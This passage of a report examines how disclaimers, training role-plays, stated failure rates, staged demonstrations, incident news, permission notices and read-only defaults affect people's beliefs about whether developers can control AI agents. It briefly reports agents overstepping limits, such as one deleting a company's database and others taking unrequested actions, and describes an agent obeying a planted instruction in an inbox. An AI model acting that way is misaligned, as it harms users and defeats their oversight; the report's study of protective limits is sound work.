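All these results are about accuracy. A person who doubts an answer can check it before using it, but an agent may act before anyone checks. People who read "AI can make mistakes" also don't learn whether the company could prevent those mistakes, so they could still believe that the next update will stop them.

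### What people like to read

Google and the research arm of the Ad Council, an American non-profit that runs public information campaigns, asked directly about such messages in a survey of 1,503 people in the US from 8 to 14 May 2025 (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). The sample matched the census on age, gender, race, region and household income.

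Most respondents already knew that generative AI makes mistakes, which is what a general disclaimer would tell them. Seventy percent said it does so at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never. Users and non-users were about equally aware of mistakes. Most respondents also said that generative AI at least sometimes gets facts wrong, makes things up, contradicts experts, makes typos and fails to follow the instructions in a prompt. The last of these is the closest to a belief about control, but it concerns the user's control rather than the developer's.

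Respondents also said whether they check the AI's results, and why. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Those 890 were only 59% of the sample, and people who check may have been more willing to write about it. About a quarter compared results with other sources. But 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which won't catch a plausible mistake. Others said they had stopped checking as they came to trust the AI, or that checking would waste the time they were trying to save.

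Kelley and colleagues asked respondents to highlight which words in sample texts they liked or found helpful, and which they didn't. Four people marked "Verify the results" positively for each person who marked it negatively, while the ratio for "but AI can make mistakes" was only 1.5 to 1. Respondents particularly disliked text about AI giving inconsistent results. The researchers therefore advise companies to avoid vague, repeated warnings and to explain clearly how to check results.

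This advice is useful for writing a message that people won't resent, but the researchers did not test whether any of the texts changed what people did. Liking a message is not evidence that it works. A person can approve of "Verify the results" and verify nothing, or dislike a warning that stops them from sharing a password.

Some of the language respondents liked most, such as "constantly improving" and "rigorous testing", could make people overestimate developers' control. Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies describe both their safety processes and their improvements. Even if these descriptions are true, a reader who learns that a company tests rigorously, but not what tests can miss, may conclude that it has ruled out more failures than it has. Google, which employs several of the researchers, benefits from messages that present AI favourably.

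The survey suggests that some people would welcome better information. Respondents asked how often AI is wrong, which subjects it handles more reliably and whether it would keep making mistakes "indefinitely". The last question is about what developers will be able to control, and neither "AI can make mistakes" nor "Verify the results" answers it.

### Explaining that models are trained

Someone who thinks programmers wrote a chatbot's rules has reason to expect a guarantee about how it will behave. That expectation should weaken if they learn that developers train models, and that training makes particular behaviours more or less likely.

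In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested a lesson of this kind on 274 US adults in December 2025. About half played a language model in training. They predicted the next token, imitated sample answers and then chose which of two responses would earn the higher reward, while a score showed how well they were doing. The rest watched an 11-minute video on the history of AI.

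People who had done the role-play rated their own knowledge and skills with AI at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Everyone then dealt with an AI that asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money for no particular reason or recommended a hotel. The role-play reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%. If the AI had persuaded half of the video group, for example, it would have persuaded about 37% of the role-play group. The estimate is imprecise, and a reduction anywhere from 4% to 65% would fit the data.

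It is less clear that the lesson improved people's judgement. The AI persuaded fewer of the people who had done the role-play in all three situations, including the appeal for a real charity. This result resembles that of the invented general warning. Among those who paid, the role-play group gave more to the charity than the video group ($71.81 against $62.54) and less to the AI that had no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). This may mean that they learned to tell the two apart, but the comparison leaves out everyone who paid nothing.

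The role-play also included examples of manipulative messages and showed how a model can use emotional appeals. These may have made people harder to persuade even if learning about training had no effect. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups (0.43 points out of 7 after the role-play and 0.37 after the video), so the lesson did not work simply by making people trust AI less.

Fan and colleagues measured persuasion and self-rated knowledge, and their results could mislead someone interested in developer control. As participants progressed, the software told them which abilities they had gained, including giving "safety-aware responses". A participant could reasonably conclude that the last stage of training makes a model safe. To correct an overestimate of developers' control, the lesson would also have to show a well-trained model failing on a request it had never seen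 in training.

Explaining how models work can also make people more comfortable with them. In Chen and colleagues' video experiment, people who learned how a language model generates text felt more positive about these models than people who saw no video (4.98 versus 4.48 out of 7).

The effects of a lesson may not last. Fan and colleagues tested people straight after the role-play. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that a short school workshop improved students' use of a language model for science problems two days later. The researchers don't know whether the benefit lasted longer. They also assigned students by class timetable rather than at random, so the groups may have differed beforehand.

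### Stating how often an agent fails

People need to know the failure rate to weigh a risk. If the accountant knew that her agent had a 3% chance of causing a serious failure in a year, she could see that full access was a bad choice.

There seems to be no trial in which people learned an agent's failure rate and then decided what access to give it. Chen and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that telling people how accurate a system is can increase their reliance on it, while expressing uncertainty can reduce it. Greater reliance can be appropriate, since people who think agents fail constantly should give them more access when they learn that failures are rare. A message that could only make people more cautious would not produce calibrated beliefs.

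Bo and colleagues tested highlighting that marked the words a model had been unlikely to choose. A word can be unlikely even when the answer is not, because the same answer can be phrased in many ways. People took longer to read the highlighted advice and thought it less accurate and less helpful, but they did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Showing people a measure of uncertainty may only make them uneasy if it doesn't track the risk they care about.

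How a company states a rate could matter as much as the rate itself. The company behind the accountant's agent could truthfully describe the same 3% risk as "one failure in 600,000 messages" or "3 in 100 customers will have a serious failure this year". The first sounds negligible, but only the second helps a customer decide whether to connect an account.

A stated rate also needs to come with the conditions it was measured under, because a rate measured on ordinary messages is a poor guide to the rate under attack. If the company's tests establish only an upper limit, customers may remember that limit as the rate.

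### Seeing an agent fail

People may learn more from watching a system fail than from reading that it can. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) had 577 people use an AI to generate diagrams and made it fail on 10%, 30% or 50% of them. People who saw more errors used the AI less. The researchers found no significant difference between the effects of errors on easy and hard diagrams, though they had expected errors on easy ones to reduce use more.

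This experiment is about accuracy, and its error rates were high enough for people to notice. Serious failures by an agent are much rarer. Most customers like the accountant would see none in a year and would conclude that the agent is safe, while the rest would find out otherwise only after the damage was done. The drivers who became more mistaken about their car's abilities after a trouble-free trip had also seen no failures.

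People learn even less from an agent's success on a minor task. In an Accenture survey reported by Chain Store Age, 31% of consumers said they would be more at ease with autonomous agents after one had made a minor purchase for them without trouble, provided they had protections such as permissions they could set and a way to override the agent. But an agent that bungled one purchase in 100 would still get the first one right 99% of the time. A good first purchase hardly distinguishes that agent from one that never bungles a purchase, and it shows almost nothing about how either would handle an email from an attacker.

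A staged demonstration could show people a rare failure without the harm. Before connecting a mailbox, a user might watch the agent obey a planted instruction in a practice inbox, then watch read-only access stop it from carrying out the same instruction. This would show both the limits of training and the value of limiting access. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a demonstration changes people's decisions to grant access. It might also frighten people too much, so it would need to come with a failure rate. A single vivid failure can't show whether failures happen once in ten cases or once in a million.

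### News of incidents

Most people will hear about agents' failures from the news. *Consumer trust in autonomous agents sinks following security incidents* (McConvey, October 2026) reported a fall in consumers' trust. The security incidents may well have caused the fall, since a report of an agent leaking data is an obvious reason to trust agents less.

But a fall in trust after incidents does not show that the incidents caused it. Trust might have fallen because of other news about AI, because people's own agents had disappointed them, or because more sceptical people had started using agents. A pollster could test the explanation by asking the same people before and after an incident, then comparing those who had heard of it with those who hadn't. This comparison would still be imperfect, because people who follow news about AI differ from those who don't. Showing a report of an incident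 to randomly chosen people would provide better evidence.

Other evidence from 2026 points the other way. In June, *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent more* (Hale, 2026) described the Accenture survey as showing that trust in agents was still rising, with 74% of consumers trusting a personal agent more than their best friend. The difference between two surveys' figures would not measure a change in trust, because a different question or sample can easily move a result by more than any incident would. The comparison with a best friend is also hard to interpret. Many people would trust a shopping agent over a friend to find a cheap flight, but few would mean that its developer had ruled out failures.

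Trust is also the wrong measure of whether people have corrected an overestimate of developer control. After a breach, they may trust agents less because they think the company was careless or hackers are clever, or because they now realise that nobody can fully control a model. Only that realisation would correct the overestimate. In the experiment, the 97 people who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI became less confident in safety testing but did not hold developers any less responsible.

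What people learn from an incident probably depends on how much the report explains. A headline saying that an AI agent deleted a company's database gives a general warning. A fuller report on the Replit deletion could explain that the agent had permission to change live data, and that telling it to stop was no substitute for removing that permission. Readers would then know what to check in their own accounts. This comparison is also untested.

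### Notices when an agent asks for access

A notice that appears when an agent requests access can describe the specific action, and it reaches people while they can still refuse. The developer could also use it to state what they can and can't rule out. For example, an email agent that requests permission to delete mail might show: "This agent could permanently delete your mail. We can't rule out that a stranger's message would cause it to do so. Allow it only to read mail?"

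Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant is the closest test, because every prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Among participants who decided on every action, the approval rate was 54 points higher for required actions than for unrequested ones, close to the 60 points for the invented specific notice. When an AI model handled the more routine actions, participants saw 10 prompts instead of 18, and the gap was still 51 points.

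They also distinguished between the unrequested actions. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 allowed the assistant to call the airport, 12 allowed it to delete a work timesheet permanently and seven allowed it to announce publicly that they were travelling.

These results show that lay users can judge actions they understand, but they don't show that the plain descriptions were responsible, because no group saw vaguer ones for comparison. The prompts also described what the assistant would do and gave no information about the developer. Adding "we cannot rule this out" might make people more careful, or they might skip it as legal boilerplate.

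An agent's explanation could do harm. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), explanations in a large experiment made people rely more on chatbots' answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot cited sources or contradicted itself while explaining them. This evidence is about the accuracy of answers, but a similar effect is plausible for agents. If an agent tells an accountant it needs to send a tax return because the client asked for it, she may approve a harmful request she would otherwise have questioned. A link to the original email would let her check the explanation.

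People stop paying attention to notices if they see too many, as they do with permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends making important actions easier to review without constantly interrupting the user. It also suggests distinguishing what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked for. For example, the accountant may have given her agent permission to send attachments, but a notice could still flag one she didn't ask it to send.

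### When people become too cautious

A warning can overcorrect, so that people who once thought agents couldn't fail come to believe they fail all the time. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 UK adults for the payments company ACI Worldwide, 60% said they would stop using an AI shopping agent after a single mistake (Mitchell, 2026, *UK consumers wary of AI shopping agents & payments*). The share who would actually stop is probably lower, because people often keep using products they say they would abandon.

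Abandoning an agent after one mistake can also be sensible. Suppose a shopper thinks an agent is equally likely to get one purchase in 1,000 wrong or one in 20. If its first purchase is wrong, the chance that it has the higher error rate rises from 50% to 98%, and the shopper should probably stop using it. If the first mistake comes after 200 good purchases, that chance is only about 0.2%, because an agent with the higher error rate would almost certainly have failed earlier. Stopping then would be an overcorrection, unless the mistake was very costly.

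Mitchell also reports that 69% of respondents did not trust AI even when it followed rules they had set. Whether this distrust is excessive depends on the rules. An AI can break an instruction such as "never spend more than $50", but it can't overspend on a bank card with a $50 limit if the bank has set the limit up correctly. If a message taught people to distrust both equally, they would lose a good reason to use access limits. A useful message has to lower confidence in training while keeping or raising confidence in limits outside the model.

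The same warning will also reach people with very different views. In the SEON survey that Bacudo described, 65% of Boomers were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card, compared with 34% of Millennials. A warning strong enough to affect someone who approves everything might cause someone who already refuses most requests to stop using agents. A trial that reported only averages could miss this, because people's average estimate of the failure rate might become more accurate even if half of them became less accurate.

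### The case for safer defaults

Perhaps companies should put less effort into informing users and more into limiting agents' access from the start. A read-only default protects users who have never thought about developer control, are tired, or didn't read the notice, and its protection doesn't fade after a week.

Yan's results offer some support. Participants who wrote their own rules chose "never" for only 16 of their 140 rules, but those 16 blocked all 31 of the unrequested actions they covered. Where participants chose "ask", they refused only a third of the unrequested actions. Participants chose "never" for actions they particularly disliked, so they might have refused more of those anyway, but the "never" rules did not depend on participants noticing anything.

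The 100 requests can show what a default might achieve. Suppose an agent can't take any action that is impossible to undo, and that this rules out 16 of the 20 harmful requests and 12 of the 80 useful ones. Users decide on the rest, approving them at the same rates as before. (These figures are also invented.)

| | Harmful requests approved | Useful requests approved |
|---|---|---|
| No notice or default | 18 | 76 |
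| Specific notice | 6 | 72 |
| Safer default | 4 | 65 |
| Both | 1 | 61 |

Although nobody learns anything from the default, it prevents slightly more harm than the notice. It also blocks more useful actions. The default is the better choice if a harmful action does at least three or four times as much harm as a useful action does good.

One objection to defaults is that people want different things. *PrivacySIM* (2026) bases this objection on Wu and colleagues' study of an imaginary personal assistant. In that study, the same person would share a kind of data for one purpose but not another, and few requests got the same answer from everyone. *PrivacySIM* therefore argues for predicting each person's preferences in context instead of setting one default for all. But preferences are a poor guide where people misjudge the risk. If someone wants to give full access because they think the developer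 has made failure impossible, a system that learned their preferences would reproduce that mistake.

Software also has to recognise which actions a default covers. Yan used an AI model to sort agents' tools into categories such as deleting things and spending money, then simulated a "never" rule for each category. The model would have let through 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked, and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced the share wrongly let through to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. A read-only credential avoids the problem of recognising which actions are covered.

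Users can usually change a default, and those who overestimate developer control see the least reason to keep it. If half the users in the example turned it off, people would approve an average of 11 harmful requests, more than with the specific notice alone. A company could lock the default, but then the accountant's agent could never send an email, even to a client waiting for one.

People's beliefs about developer control therefore still matter under a safer default, mainly when they decide whether to turn that default off. A notice at that point would interrupt each user once rather than many times a day. It could explain which protection they would be removing and why the model's training can't replace it.
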